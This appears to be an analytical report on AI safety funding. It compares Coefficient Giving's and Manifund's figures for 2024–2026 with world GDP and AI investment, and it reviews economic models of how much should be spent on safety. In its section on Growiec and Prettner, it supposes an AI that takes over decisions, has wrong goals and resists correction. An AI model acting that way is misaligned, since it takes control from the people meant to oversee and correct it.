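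Clerical errors can also change a total. Longterm Wiki's *GovAI — General Support (November 2024)* lists $600,000 over three years. According to the grant text, GovAI received another grant in the same month, so someone cleaning up the data could easily delete one of them as a duplicate. The site also marks the record as having failed its source check, so the amount needs confirming before anyone adds it to a total.

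### How much of Coefficient's jump is real

Manifund's figure for Coefficient's AI safety giving in 2025 is more than six times McAleese's figure for 2024, partly because McAleese picked out individual grants for AI safety, while Manifund added up everything on the public lists of two funds. Coefficient's own figures use the same definition in both years and show much slower growth.

| Coefficient Giving | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
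|---|---|---|---|
| McAleese for 2024, Manifund for 2025 | $63.6m | $409m | 6.4 times |
| Technical safety, security and field-building | $168m | $351m | 2.1 times |
| Technical AI safety only | $46m | $157m | 3.4 times |

The apparent rise is $345 million, but on Coefficient's broader definition it is $183 million, so slightly more than half of the rise is real. Of the other $162 million, $104 million comes from the low starting figure for 2024 and $58 million from the high figure for 2025.

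The starting figure is low partly because the public database, as Berger warned, generally leaves out grants that Coefficient advises for donors other than Good Ventures (Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation). Those other donors supplied about 15 per cent of the money that Coefficient raised or directed in 2024. If their share was the same for AI safety, they gave about $25 million of the $168 million, which would be roughly a quarter of the missing $104 million. Training grants filed elsewhere, and grants published after McAleese's count in January 2025, could account for much of the rest.

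The number of grants also suggests that the 2025 list is incomplete, as Manifund suspected. Manifund found 226 grants in the two funds, but Coefficient reports more than 200 for technical safety alone, worth $157 million. If the public list contained all of those, the remaining grants, at most 26, would share about $252 million, or nearly $10 million each. That is unlikely, because Coefficient makes many smaller grants for policy and training, so some technical grants were probably never on the list. Manifund's $409 million may therefore leave out some AI safety funding, as well as including money that has little to do with AI safety.

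Spending on technical research grew fastest, from $46 million to $157 million. If these amounts are included in the broader totals, the rest of the spending in those totals grew by 59 per cent, from $122 million to $194 million, and technical research accounted for three-fifths of the real increase.

Some of this growth was catching up. In early 2025 Berger said Coefficient's technical spending had been too slow the year before. He blamed trouble hiring senior staff and disappointment with earlier results, and thought Coefficient had been slow to see that better AI models were making safety experiments more useful. Coefficient then invited proposals for at least $40 million of technical work, which contributed to the 2025 total.

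Counting multi-year grants in a single year slightly exaggerates the increase. If the technical figure includes the whole FAR.AI grant, counting only one of its three years would lower the figure from $157 million to $138 million. Technical giving would still have tripled, although a full comparison would also spread the multi-year grants from 2024 over their terms.

### The share of world GDP

World output was $118.35 trillion in 2025, according to the World Bank's *Gross Domestic Product for World* (2026). The IMF (2025) had projected 1 per cent less, $117.2 trillion, and $123.6 trillion for 2026.

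Manifund's total of $566 million for 2025 is 0.0005 per cent of that year's world GDP. That is $4.78 per million dollars of GDP, or about seven cents for each person alive. The $1.85 billion expected for 2026 would be 0.0015 per cent, or $15 per million.

McAleese's total for 2024 was almost exactly $1 per million dollars of world GDP. The rise to $4.78 is as misleading as the jump at Coefficient, and for much the same reason. With Coefficient's own figures for both years, the totals are about $1.90 for 2024 and $4.30 for 2025. That comparison also overstates the growth, because the 2024 total leaves out several funders.

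Weiss-Blatt's $2.879 billion is a running total, so it should be divided by world GDP over several years. The IMF's figures for 2017 to 2026 add up to about $1,003 trillion, which makes her total $2.87 per million dollars of GDP. Dividing by a single year's GDP would give more than $20 per million. The field spent so little before 2017 that leaving out the earlier years hardly matters.

The choice of exchange rates matters more than the choice between World Bank and IMF figures. Economists sometimes convert national incomes at purchasing power parity, which adjusts for differences between countries in the price of things like haircuts and flats. On that basis the IMF put world output in 2025 at $209 trillion, which would cut the $4.78 to $2.71. Market exchange rates suit this comparison better because most of the counted money pays for American and British salaries and for chips sold on a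 world market.

A low estimate should cover technical alignment only. Coefficient's $157 million for technical safety in 2025 is 45 per cent of its broader total, which is within the range of a third to a half assumed earlier for Weiss-Blatt's map. If other funders spent 20 to 40 per cent of their money on technical work, the 2025 total for technical safety was between $188 million and $220 million.

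Only part of that total was for alignment. Coefficient's technical team spent about $25 million on tests of what AI agents can do, in a year when its technical commitments came to roughly $50 million. These tests help people judge the danger, but they don't make a system's aims any safer. Halving the technical total to allow for such work gives about $100 million for alignment in 2025. The true share may have been higher, since spending on tests was unusually large that year.

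A high estimate adds the companies' own safety compute to Manifund's total. Epoch AI, citing The Information, reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training models in 2025. Applying the 6 per cent safety share that the company measured over one week in 2026 gives $246 million. The earlier estimates of Anthropic's figure for 2026 ranged from $700 million to $1 billion.

The estimate for OpenAI is more uncertain because the company has not published the share of its compute that goes to safety research. Its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025, according to Epoch AI. If 1 to 4 per cent went to safety research, the cost was $170 million to $670 million in 2025 and would be $500 million to $2 billion in 2026. The 1 per cent figure matches the lowest reported share for OpenAI's former Superalignment team,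 and the 4 per cent figure matches the share of all its compute that Anthropic uses for safety research.

| Estimate | 2025 | Per $1m of world GDP | 2026 (expected) | Per $1m of world GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low: technical alignment only | $94m–$110m | $0.80–$0.93 | $310m–$390m | $2.50–$3.20 |
| Middle: Manifund's list | $566m | $4.78 | $1.85bn | $15 |
| High: the list plus safety compute at Anthropic and OpenAI | $1.0bn–$1.5bn | $8–$12 | $3.1bn–$4.9bn | $25–$39 |

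The 2026 row for alignment assumes that technical work keeps its 2025 share of Coefficient's giving. The totals range from roughly 0.0001 to 0.001 per cent of world GDP in 2025, and from 0.0003 to 0.004 per cent in 2026. The highest figure in each year is about 16 times the lowest, so even a large error in the GDP figures would matter little by comparison.

Actual spending could exceed the high estimate, which leaves out Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese companies, the salaries of safety staff at every company, and all government spending. Adding the UK AI Security Institute's whole budget for 2025/26, about $88 million, would raise the 2025 figures by 74 cents per million dollars of world GDP, though little of that money would be for alignment.

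The 2026 figures also depend on how reliable the plans are. In March 2026 Coefficient Giving warned that its AI giving might not "increase dramatically" that year, because it might put long-term growth first. By September that giving was on track to almost triple. Since the outlook changed that much in six months, the final total could also differ considerably from the latest forecast.

### Other spending on the same scale

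GiveWell, which directs money mainly to health programmes in poor countries, committed $418 million in grants in 2025. This figure is a good comparison for Manifund's list because both consist mostly of promised money and depend heavily on gifts from a few rich donors.

| Spending | Amount | Per $1m of world GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient's biosecurity grants, 2025 | $65m | $0.55 |
| GiveWell's grants, 2025 | $418m | $3.53 |
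| Manifund's AI safety list, 2025 | $566m | $4.78 |
| Manifund's AI safety list, 2026 (expected) | $1.85bn | $15 |
| Britain's planned payment to EU programmes, 2026/27 | about $2.8bn | $23 |

Donors on Manifund's list gave about a third more to AI safety in 2025 than GiveWell committed to its causes. The gap should widen in 2026, when GiveWell expects its grants to approach or exceed $1 billion, or about $8 per million of world GDP. Manifund's list covers most of the known philanthropic money for AI safety, but GiveWell is only one evaluator and governments pay for most health care, so these figures don't show that the world spends more on AI safety than on global health.

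A narrower comparison is within one funder, Coefficient Giving, whose AI safety and biosecurity grants both aim to prevent catastrophes. In 2025 it committed more than five times as much to AI safety as to biosecurity.

Britain's payment for shared programmes, including research, is $23 per million dollars of world output, an amount a single country can spend without most of its citizens noticing. It is larger than total philanthropic spending on AI safety in 2026, though most of the research it supports has nothing to do with AI. The high estimate for AI safety spending in 2026, which includes company compute, would exceed Britain's payment.

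### What a share of GDP cannot show

World GDP covers a single year, but much of the money promised in 2026 will pay for work in later years. If Coefficient's $1 billion were spent over two years on average, and every other funder's money were spent in 2026, the 2026 figure would fall from $15 to about $11 per million dollars of world GDP. Payments from earlier grants would then have to be added, so a proper count of the year's spending could be above or below $11.

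The share also does not measure how much research the money buys, which depends on salaries and on how much of the work AI agents can do. The cost of solving alignment does not depend on the size of the world economy either. If spending had stayed at $566 million in 2026, growth in world output alone would have cut the share from $4.78 to $4.58 per million dollars of output, although the money would have paid for nearly the same work.

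Dividing by world GDP also compares the spending with the whole world's income, although a few people and companies supply most of the money. According to Mint, Anthropic's seven founders each planned to sell about $250 million of shares when the company went public, at an assumed price of $74 a share. Their combined sales would come to about $1.75 billion, nearly as much as all the funders on Manifund's list expected to give in 2026.

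## How much economic models say should be spent

The world is on course to spend about 0.0015 per cent of its GDP on AI safety in 2026. Economists who have modelled how much it should spend get figures hundreds or thousands of times higher. The best known, Charles Jones of Stanford University, concludes in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* that spending at least 1 per cent of GDP a year is justified in most of the cases he considers. For the United States alone, that would be more than $310 billion a year, according to Gilson (2026), who interviewed Jones for Stanford's business school.

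### From Covid to the value of a life

Jones starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, which cost the United States about 4 per cent of GDP. If AI is at least as dangerous as Covid was, a similar sacrifice could make sense. He concedes that 4 per cent may not have been the right amount. In an earlier model, he, Robert Hall and Peter Klenow assumed a mortality rate of 0.44 per cent and found that society would have paid 28 per cent of GDP to avoid the pandemic.

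Such numbers follow from the value governments place on a life. American agencies use about $10 million when deciding whether a safety rule is worth its cost. At that value, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). But the $10 million covers all of a person's remaining life, perhaps 40 years or more. If the danger will arise once in the next 10 to 20 years, people can spread the payment over that time, which Jones calculates as 5 to 10 per cent of income a year.

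That would be the price of removing the whole risk. Real spending removes only part of it, so Jones adds a measure of how effective the spending is. In his model, a typical person divides their income between consumption and reducing a one-off risk of extinction. The best division satisfies

s ÷ (1 − s) = η × δ × v

Here s is the share of income spent on reducing the risk, and δ is the risk. The value of the person's remaining life, v, is about 180 years of consumption, because $10 million is roughly 180 times the $56,000 that the average American consumes in a year. The effectiveness of spending, η, is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 per cent. Jones thinks 0.01 is a cautious value for η. With a 1 per cent risk, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 0.018, so the person should spend about 1.8 per cent of income.

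The calculation counts only people who are already alive. In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley also argue that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes, even if those governments give no weight to future generations. They prefer this argument because a democratic government could not base its policy on the usual appeal to future generations, which would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today.

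### When the answer is large and when it is zero

In the full model, Jones assumes a 1 per cent risk of extinction that arrives after ten years. He also assumes that spending can remove at most half of the risk, and that spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The best choice is to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1 per cent to 0.67 per cent. The table shows what happens when he changes one assumption at a time.

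| Assumption | Best spending, share of GDP a year |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5 per cent | 8.3% |
| Risk of 2 per cent | 23.2% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP removes four-fifths of the removable risk | 12.5% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| The danger is 20 years away | 10.2% |
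| Future people count, as many as are alive now | 29.5% |

Recommended spending falls below the baseline when spending is less effective, because it is then not worth as much money, and also when it is more effective, because less money is needed.

If spending is weak enough, the best amount is zero. In Jones's approximation, spending is worthwhile only if

ξ × T × W > 1

where ξ is the fraction of the removable risk that a year's GDP would remove, T is the number of years until the danger arrives, and W is what people would pay to be rid of the removable risk, in years of GDP. The baseline gives 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. Making either the spending or the removable share of the risk five times smaller brings the result down to 0.6, and a risk of 0.1 per cent brings it down to 0.3. In all three cases people should spend nothing.

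Because the true values are unknown, Jones ran the model 10 million times with values drawn at random, including risks from 0 to 2 per cent. Recommended spending averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP. It was at least 1 per cent of GDP in 65.1 per cent of runs and zero in 33.1 per cent. Fewer than 2 per cent of runs fell in between, so the result is almost always either a huge programme or none. When Jones allowed risks of up to 10 per cent, the average recommendation rose to 20.7 per cent of GDP and the share of runs with no spending fell to 12.8 per cent.

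### A problem with the units

The baseline result conflicts with Jones's own value of a life. Spending 15.8 per cent of GDP a year for ten years adds up to 1.58 years of GDP, or about $134,000 for each American. In return, each person's risk of death falls by a third of a percentage point. At Jones's value of $10 million a life, that reduction is worth about $33,000, so someone who valued life this way would refuse to pay for it.

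The cause appears to be a mismatch of units in the March 2025 version of the paper. Its equations compare the value of a life, measured in years of consumption, with one year of lost consumption, although people would pay for ten years. Counting all ten years makes the cost ten times larger relative to the benefit. The simple formula then gives about 0.18 per cent of GDP, and the baseline answer becomes zero. Spending a full year's GDP would cost each American $85,000 and reduce the risk by a quarter of a percentage point, which is worth $25,000 per person.

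Even with the full cost included, the best level of spending is large again if the risk is higher. It is 8.3 per cent of GDP for a 5 per cent risk and 15.8 per cent for a 10 per cent risk. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the question. Counting future people as he does in the table would also make the best level positive again for a 1 per cent risk, at about 5 per cent of GDP.

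His simulations change more. By a rough recalculation, spending would be justified in only about one run in six when the risk is at most 2 per cent, and in about half when it can reach 10 per cent. The claim that 1 per cent of GDP is justified in most cases therefore depends on either a risk of several per cent or some concern for future generations. But even 0.18 per cent of GDP would be about 120 times the share the world is expected to spend in 2026.

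### A share of consumption for ever

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) ask how much of its consumption humanity should give up every year, forever, to avoid a catastrophe. "P(doom)" is a common name for the probability that AI causes human extinction or permanently takes away people's power over their future.

They imagine an AI that does every economically valuable task better than people. If people keep making the main decisions, they slow everything down, and the economy grows by 1.75 per cent a year. If the AI takes over those decisions, growth could reach 20 to 30 per cent. But an AI in charge may have the wrong goals from the start, or it may start with good goals that later go wrong and then resist correction. The probability of doom is therefore

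p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

where p₁ is the probability that such an AI arrives, p₂ that it takes over, p₃ that its goals are wrong from the start, and p₄ that people cannot correct it later. If each is 0.5, the result is about 19 per cent.

Growiec and Prettner do not claim to know these probabilities. They first calculate how much risk an imaginary planner, acting for all of humanity, would accept in return for faster growth. The answer depends mostly on risk aversion, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. At a value of 1, doubling a person's consumption halves the benefit of the next dollar, and at 2 it cuts the benefit to a quarter. Above 1, consumption alone can improve life only up to a limit, so even the benefit of enormous wealth is small compared with the loss of everyone's future.

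| Risk aversion | Largest acceptable risk of immediate extinction |
|---|---|
| 1 | 45% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% |
| 2 | about 0.001% |

These figures assume 30 per cent growth after a takeover and a 3 per cent discount rate, which means the planner gives each year about 3 per cent less weight than the one before. Growiec and Prettner consider a risk aversion of 1.5 realistic. At that value, the planner would accept certain extinction only if it came at least 196 years after the takeover.

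To find how much the planner would pay, the paper sets risk aversion at 1, which gives the lowest prices in the range it treats as plausible.

| Danger to avoid | Share of consumption given up every year |
|---|---|
| Certain extinction after 100 years | 92% |
| 10 per cent chance of immediate extinction | 87.5% |
| The same, plus a 10 per cent chance of extinction 50 years later | 93.9% |
| 1 per cent chance of each | 25% |

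The price of avoiding an immediate risk p follows from a short formula:

share given up = 1 − e^(−p × (ln C + g ÷ ρ))

In this formula, g is the growth rate, ρ is the discount rate and C is today's consumption as a multiple of the minimum needed to live. With 30 per cent growth and a 3 per cent discount rate, g ÷ ρ is 10. The published results imply that ln C is about 10.8. A 10 per cent risk therefore gives 1 − e^(−2.08), or 87.5 per cent.

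In this model, people who gave up seven-eighths of their consumption would return to today's living standards in about seven years, because the economy grows so fast. If growth were slower, they would be poor for much longer. Even at 5 per cent growth, the planner would give up 71 per cent of consumption.

Growiec and Prettner's case against building the AI depends more on the value of C than their case for spending does. An ln C of 10.8 means that people now consume about 47,000 times the minimum, which would fit American consumption if the minimum were $1 a year. With a more realistic minimum of $1,000, the largest acceptable risk at a risk aversion of 1.5 would rise from 0.28 per cent to about 9 per cent. The planner might then build an AI that the planner would reject under Growiec and Prettner's figures. The price of avoiding a 10 per cent risk would change much less, from 87.5 to 75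 per cent of consumption.

They also argue that the planner would pay at least 10 per cent of consumption even on the estimate of Yann LeCun, an AI researcher and well-known sceptic about existential risk. But their calculation uses a 1 per cent chance of immediate extinction and a 1 per cent chance of later extinction, both of which apply only if a takeover has happened. LeCun's overall estimate is below 0.01 per cent, because he thinks a takeover is very unlikely. Putting 0.01 per cent into the formula gives about 0.2 per cent of consumption a year, which is still far more than the world spends.

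All of these figures are for eliminating the risk completely. The model has no equivalent of Jones's measure of how effectively spending reduces risk, so it shows what safety would be worth, not how much to pay for research that might fail. In the model, a programme that cut the risk from 10 to 9 per cent would be worth about 19 per cent of consumption a year, but Growiec and Prettner do not estimate what it would cost. They acknowledge that individual attitudes to risk may be a poor guide to how humanity should treat extinction, and ask readers to treat their results "with due caution".

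### Who should give up compute

Gan models one leading AI company whose budget is measured in compute. At the start, the company uses 50 per cent of its compute for capability research, 5 per cent for safety research and 45 per cent for customers. A regulator wants more safety research and has to decide whether to take the compute for it from customers or from capability research.

The model covers the 18 months between an AI that fully automates coding and one that beats top human experts at almost everything. Gan assumes a 75 per cent probability of losing control of AI in that time if the company goes at full speed. Gan took these numbers from *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of policy proposals from the forecasting group AI Futures Project. The group says it is highly uncertain and offers the numbers only as an example, so Gan also tries a starting probability of 25 per cent.

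The regulator may deprive customers of no more than 11.5 per cent of the services they would have received during the 18 months, or about two months' worth. It may not delay any step in capability by more than a year. The table shows what it can achieve within those limits.

| Rule | Capability | Safety | Customers | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 50% | 5% | 45% | 75.0% |
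| Customers pay, constant shares | 50% | 14.8% | 35.2% | 57.7% |
| Customers pay, one change of shares | 50% | 25.8%, then 5% | 24.2%, then 45% | 52.1% |
| Customers pay, twelve stages | 50% | over a third, falling to 5% | the rest | 51.0% |

With the lower starting probability, the twelve-stage rule cuts the risk from 25 to 14 per cent. Although the two results look different, the rule removes almost half of the total danger over the period in both cases. If H is that total danger, the probability of getting through safely is e^(−H), and H falls from 1.39 to 0.71 in the first case and from 0.29 to 0.15 in the second.

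Most of this gain comes from the assumption that safety research works well. In the model, a month of research at the original 5 per cent share reduces all later danger by about 8 per cent, so eight months would halve it. Gan chose this rate to match the AI Futures Project's guess that strict safety rules could bring the risk down to 40 per cent, which Gan took to be the effect of a 12-month pause. Extra compute has diminishing returns. Half of the learning needs no dedicated compute, and nearly tripling the safety share, from 5 to 14.8 per cent, speeds up learning by only 36 per cent.

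Timing accounts for the rest. Knowledge gained early protects against everything that comes later, and customers lose little by giving up compute early because the models are weaker and there are fewer chips. Moving safety work to the beginning lowers the probability of catastrophe from 57.7 to 51.0 per cent with no additional loss to customers.

Taking compute from capability research also slows progress, which gives safety researchers more time but exposes the world to each dangerous level of AI for longer. Under the constant-share rule, an extra unit of safety compute removes 25 per cent more danger if it comes from capability research than from customers. However, customers must then wait longer for the best model and for the chips that capability research will free up once that model exists.

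The choice therefore depends on how much of this freed compute customers could use. If they could use nearly all of it, delay would lose a lot, and the compute for alignment should come from customers' share. If their share would stay at 45 per cent, some should come from capability research too, and the best constant rule lowers the risk to 54.8 per cent. The better option changes when customers' eventual share is 63.5 per cent.

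The switching point depends on assumptions that outsiders can partly check. If capability research uses more than 64 per cent of compute at the start, it should give some up to safety, however much compute customers could use later. According to Anthropic's accounts, at least 73 per cent of its compute spending in early 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers, so Gan concludes that the extra safety compute should come from capability research. But that figure includes free users and other internal uses, so capability research's share could be below 64 per cent.

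Gan cautions that the results show what follows from one set of judgements and are not forecasts. The model leaves out how rival companies would respond and assumes that the danger ends when the 18 months do. If the danger continues afterwards, a constant safety share of about 15 per cent leaves the probability of catastrophe at 99 per cent.

Gan tested 13 versions of how safety research might work, in reply to the objection that nobody knows how productive it is. In the ten where safety research does not also improve capability, a regulator who had to choose fixed shares of compute in advance faced a probability of catastrophe at most 0.28 percentage points higher than one who knew which version was correct. In the other three, where it does (dual-use research), the difference was as large as 5.9 points under the main budget when customers could use all the freed compute. These results support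 the choice of how to divide compute, but they don't show that the division will make AI safe.

### Proposals for a minimum share

Competition gives companies a reason to spend less on safety than is optimal in these models. Jones told Gilson that each company can argue for staying in the race because the race will continue even if that company slows down, and because it may be safer than its competitors. He suggests, among other measures, taxing AI chips to pay for safety research. Others would require companies to devote a minimum share of their spending or compute to safety.

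The best-known proposed minimum is a third of AI research and development funding. Reuters' *Governments, firms should spend more on AI safety, top researchers say* (2023) reported that a group of leading AI researchers called on companies and governments in October 2023 to put at least that share into "safety and ethical use". Bengio and colleagues repeated the call in *Science* in 2024, and Scimex's *How do we manage the 'extreme risks' posed by advanced AIs?* describes their version as a third of budgets for assessing and mitigating risks. The figure is a judgement about a reasonable balance, not the result of a model like Jones's. Anthropic's share of research compute in July 2026 was about 6 per cent, less than a fifth of the proposed minimum.

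"Ethical use" could include work on bias or privacy, so a company might reach a third without doing much alignment research. The rule also ties safety spending to the size of the research budget, so a company that doubled its capability research would have to double its safety research. This is sensible if danger grows with capability, but a company whose small budget produced a dangerous breakthrough would not have to spend any more on safety.

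In 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed minimum shares of all compute, such as 70 per cent for outside customers and 25 per cent for safety research, which would leave at most 5 per cent for capability research. The safety minimum would start at about 5 per cent, low enough that companies could do little harm by misusing all of it, and would rise once the rules seemed to be working.

| Rule | Safety share of all compute | Safety share of research compute |
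|---|---|---|
| Starting shares in Gan's model | 5% | 9% |
| Best constant shares if customers pay | 14.8% | 23% |
| A third of research, starting from the same company | 18% | 33% |
| Minimums of 70 and 25 per cent | 25% | 83% |

The plan in the last row is by far the strictest because it would shrink capability research to a tenth of its original share. It is mainly meant to slow AI down, though it would also increase safety research.

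The AI Futures Project would require companies to publish the code and results of everything they did with their safety compute, with a few exceptions, to stop them from relabelling capability work as safety work. A company that used this compute to improve its models would then pay the whole cost but share the benefit with its competitors. Companies could also donate the compute to outside nonprofits. The publishing requirement might lead companies to keep their best models and methods out of safety experiments to avoid revealing them, which would make the research less useful.

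The group sees minimum shares as second best to a limit on risk, perhaps 1 per cent a month, with independent assessors inside the companies. Fixed shares slow progress most while AI is still fairly weak, but the group thinks extra time is worth more later, when the danger is greater and AI systems can help with alignment. By contrast, Gan finds that safety compute should be used early. That result could reverse only if safety research became more than about three times as productive over the 18 months. The best time to spend therefore depends largely on whether better AI systems will speed up alignment work that much.

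The Institute for Progress, a think tank, suggests a trigger instead of a permanent minimum. Regulators would first define which kinds of automated AI research are too dangerous. Once a company did such research, regulators would give it incentives to move compute and staff to safety research, to protecting society, or to spreading existing AI more widely. This would avoid burdening companies while the risk is low. But safety research might receive little of the compute, because a company could comply by moving all of it to paying customers.

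### What the models leave unmeasured

None of the three models measures the probability of a catastrophe. DT Next, an Indian newspaper, describes Jones's figures for the risk as "estimates, or guesstimates". He told Gilson, "I can’t tell you exactly what the right number is", but he is confident that it is far above present spending. He also argues that even a 1 per cent risk would justify action on an economically large scale. When his model's costs are counted over ten years, that is true only if future generations matter or spending is more effective than he assumes.

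The effectiveness of safety spending is at least as uncertain as the risk, and the models differ enormously on it. Jones assumes that spending a year's GDP, about $31 trillion for the United States, would halve the removable part of the risk. In Gan's model, eight months of safety research at one company halves the danger. At Anthropic's rate of roughly $700 million a year for safety compute, eight months would cost less than $500 million, about one sixty-thousandth of Jones's figure.

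If Gan's rate were right and money could keep buying such halvings, the best total budget under Jones's method would be only about $7 billion, even for a 1 per cent risk. Money probably can't do that, since research takes time and extra compute has diminishing returns. But the comparison shows that a best budget far below 1 per cent of GDP could mean either that safety is cheap or that nothing works. In Jones's model, the first dollar is barely more useful than the billionth, so the model is especially unreliable for budgets as small as today's, when researchers may still have cheap and valuable projects to choose from.

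The models also cover much more than alignment research. Jones includes the risk from people who use AI to do harm, and his slides for *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* list such people first, with an engineered virus as the example. Vaccines and disease monitoring could reduce that risk without making any AI system better aligned. His comparison with Covid is even broader, because most of the 4 per cent was economic activity that people gave up. The equivalent for AI might be delaying a profitable model, which would cost a great deal without increasing any research budget.

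Alignment research could not absorb such sums soon. $310 billion would pay for more than 500,000 researchers at $600,000 a year each, but McAleese counted about 600 technical AI safety researchers in 2025. Much of the money could go to compute, but people or AI systems would still have to design experiments worth running on it.

Growiec and Prettner come closer to alignment, since they leave out misuse and focus on an AI whose goals are wrong or cannot be corrected. They conclude that the world needs much more alignment research, and they compare their results with Hilton's estimate of $50 million for 2020. Spending has grown so much since then that the comparison is out of date, but it is still far below their figures. Their planner could also avoid the danger by not building the AI. Only Gan models safety research as a separate activity with its own cost, and that model does not address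 how much a government or a foundation should spend.

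## Whether spending is growing fast enough

The main funders expect to give about three times as much to AI safety in 2026 as they gave in 2025. At that pace, spending would take a little over four more years to reach 0.18 per cent of world GDP, one of the lower amounts that the economic models support. Spending is unlikely to keep growing that fast, and part of the increase comes from changes in what the lists include.

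### Growth under one definition

The table leaves out comparisons between different people's counts. The eight funders in it are those with figures for both years on Manifund's list.

| Series | Start | End | Change a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farquhar's count of organisations | $1.75m (2014) | $6.6m (2016) | +94% |
| Grants from the four main funds | $117m (2022) | $81m (2024) | −17% |
| Coefficient: technical safety, security and field-building | $168m (2024) | $351m (2025) | +109% |
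| Coefficient: the same, with its 2026 forecast | $351m (2025) | $1,000m (2026) | +185% |
| Coefficient: technical safety only | $46m (2024) | $157m (2025) | +241% |
| Eight funders on the 2026 list | $566m (2025) | $1,436m (2026, expected) | +154% |
| Technical researchers | 300 (2022) | 600 (2025) | +26% |

Funding nearly doubled each year while the field was tiny, fell after FTX collapsed, and has more than doubled each year since 2024. Total funding on Manifund's list grows by 227 per cent in 2026, but five of its thirteen funders have a zero or a blank for 2025, even though at least one of them, Astralis, was already giving money.

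Companies are missing from the table because none has published two comparable figures for its safety research. If Anthropic kept safety at 6 per cent of its research compute, its safety spending would grow as fast as the rest of its research.

### Safety money and AI money

Goldman Sachs' *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026) gives the best available figure for the money going into AI. The bank's economists started with the roughly $794 billion in capital spending by the largest American cloud companies. They added spending by private companies and firms outside the United States, and subtracted what the cloud companies were already spending in 2022. Two cross-checks, one using company profits and the other trade data, also came to around $1 trillion.

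Manifund's $1.85 billion for 2026 is $1.85 for every $1,000 of AI investment. Dividing by the cloud companies' $794 billion instead would give $2.33 and make safety look about a quarter better funded than it is.

To tell whether the ratio of AI safety spending to AI investment is rising, we need investment figures for earlier years, but Goldman Sachs gives only a total of $1.8 trillion from 2022 to the end of 2026. Subtracting 2026 leaves about $800 billion for 2023 to 2025. If investment rose every year, 2023 accounted for at most a third of that, so 2024 and 2025 together accounted for between $533 billion and $800 billion. Coefficient committed $519 million to AI safety in those two years, or 65 to 97 cents per $1,000 of AI investment. Its forecast for 2026 comes to $1.00 per $1,000.

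So the ratio is rising, though perhaps only slightly. It had almost certainly fallen before that, because the four main funds gave 31 per cent less in 2024 than in 2022 while AI investment climbed. The recent rise could disappear if we counted payments instead of grants, since many of the 2026 grants will pay for work in 2027 and 2028. At the companies closest to human-level AI, the ratio may not have risen at all, because OpenAI expected to triple its compute spending in 2026, a slightly larger increase than Coefficient's.

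Keeping the current ratio of alignment funding to AI investment will take much more money. Goldman Sachs expects AI investment to rise from 0.9 per cent of world GDP in 2026 to 1.3 per cent in 2027 and 1.4 per cent in 2028. If world GDP grows by about 5.5 per cent a year in dollars, the funders on Manifund's list would have to give $2.8 billion in 2027 and $3.2 billion in 2028 to keep up.

### Why tripling may be too slow

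AI now helps to build better AI, so the danger could grow faster than spending on safety. In Gan's scenario, compute at a leading company doubles every six months, and the last model does research ten times as fast as the first with the same chips. How much safety researchers learn depends on their share of the compute, so a safety team would need its compute to quadruple each year just to avoid falling behind.

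Events in 2026 fit this worry. According to Hindustan Times' *How the Clash Between Money and Safety Created a Monumental Crisis*, AI companies said early in the summer that they were close to having systems that could train their successors. In September OpenAI said an internal model had solved a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics, and AI development was moving much faster than expected. Evan Hubinger, a senior scientist at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10 per cent.

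Money cannot shorten some parts of research. Researchers often need the result of one experiment before they can plan the next. Training people takes even longer. A doctoral student who starts in autumn 2027 and takes five years will finish in 2032.

Growth in spending may come too late. In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers from the existential-risk and AI safety communities answered a survey before a private summit. Their median estimate was a 25 per cent chance that AI able to automate more than 90 per cent of jobs would exist by 2030, and a 50 per cent chance by 2033. The respondents already believed that AI is dangerous, so their dates are probably earlier than those of AI researchers in general. But if they are even roughly right, a smaller budget now would be much more useful than a large one in 2031.

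New organisations also need time to hire. Coefficient took only 12 days to approve the grant for Jacob Tsimerman's mathematics institute. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 451* reported in September that the institute hoped to have 10 to 30 mathematicians by January and 30 to 100 by September 2027. So even when a famous founder gets a grant unusually quickly, the money doesn't pay for a full team until about a year later.

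Coefficient Giving made a related argument to other donors in October 2025, citing a survey of experts and skilled forecasters. The respondents estimated that if AI became as good as top virologists at certain laboratory problems, the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic would rise fivefold by 2028. Leading models reached some of those abilities within months. This example concerns biology, not alignment, but it shows how quickly a danger can arrive after people begin to plan for it.

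### Too few people to spend it

Many people in the field think that money is no longer the main limit. The number of technical researchers has grown by about a quarter a year, far more slowly than the grants. The 2025 headcount found about 1,100 people in AI safety, so Manifund's total for that year was about $515,000 per person. If the field grew by another 26 per cent in 2026, that year's expected total would be $1.3 million per person. Some of the money pays for chips and some is for later years, but a field cannot usefully absorb an increase that large every year.

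Grantmakers are even scarcer. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimated that 30 to 60 people worldwide do this work. If they split the 2026 total of $1.85 billion equally, each would have to give away between $31 million and $62 million. That seems possible, since three investigators at Coefficient moved $140 million for technical safety in 2025, or about $47 million each, according to The Counterfactual, a newsletter. At that rate, it would take about 40 people to give away $1.85 billion and more than 100 to give away $5 billion.

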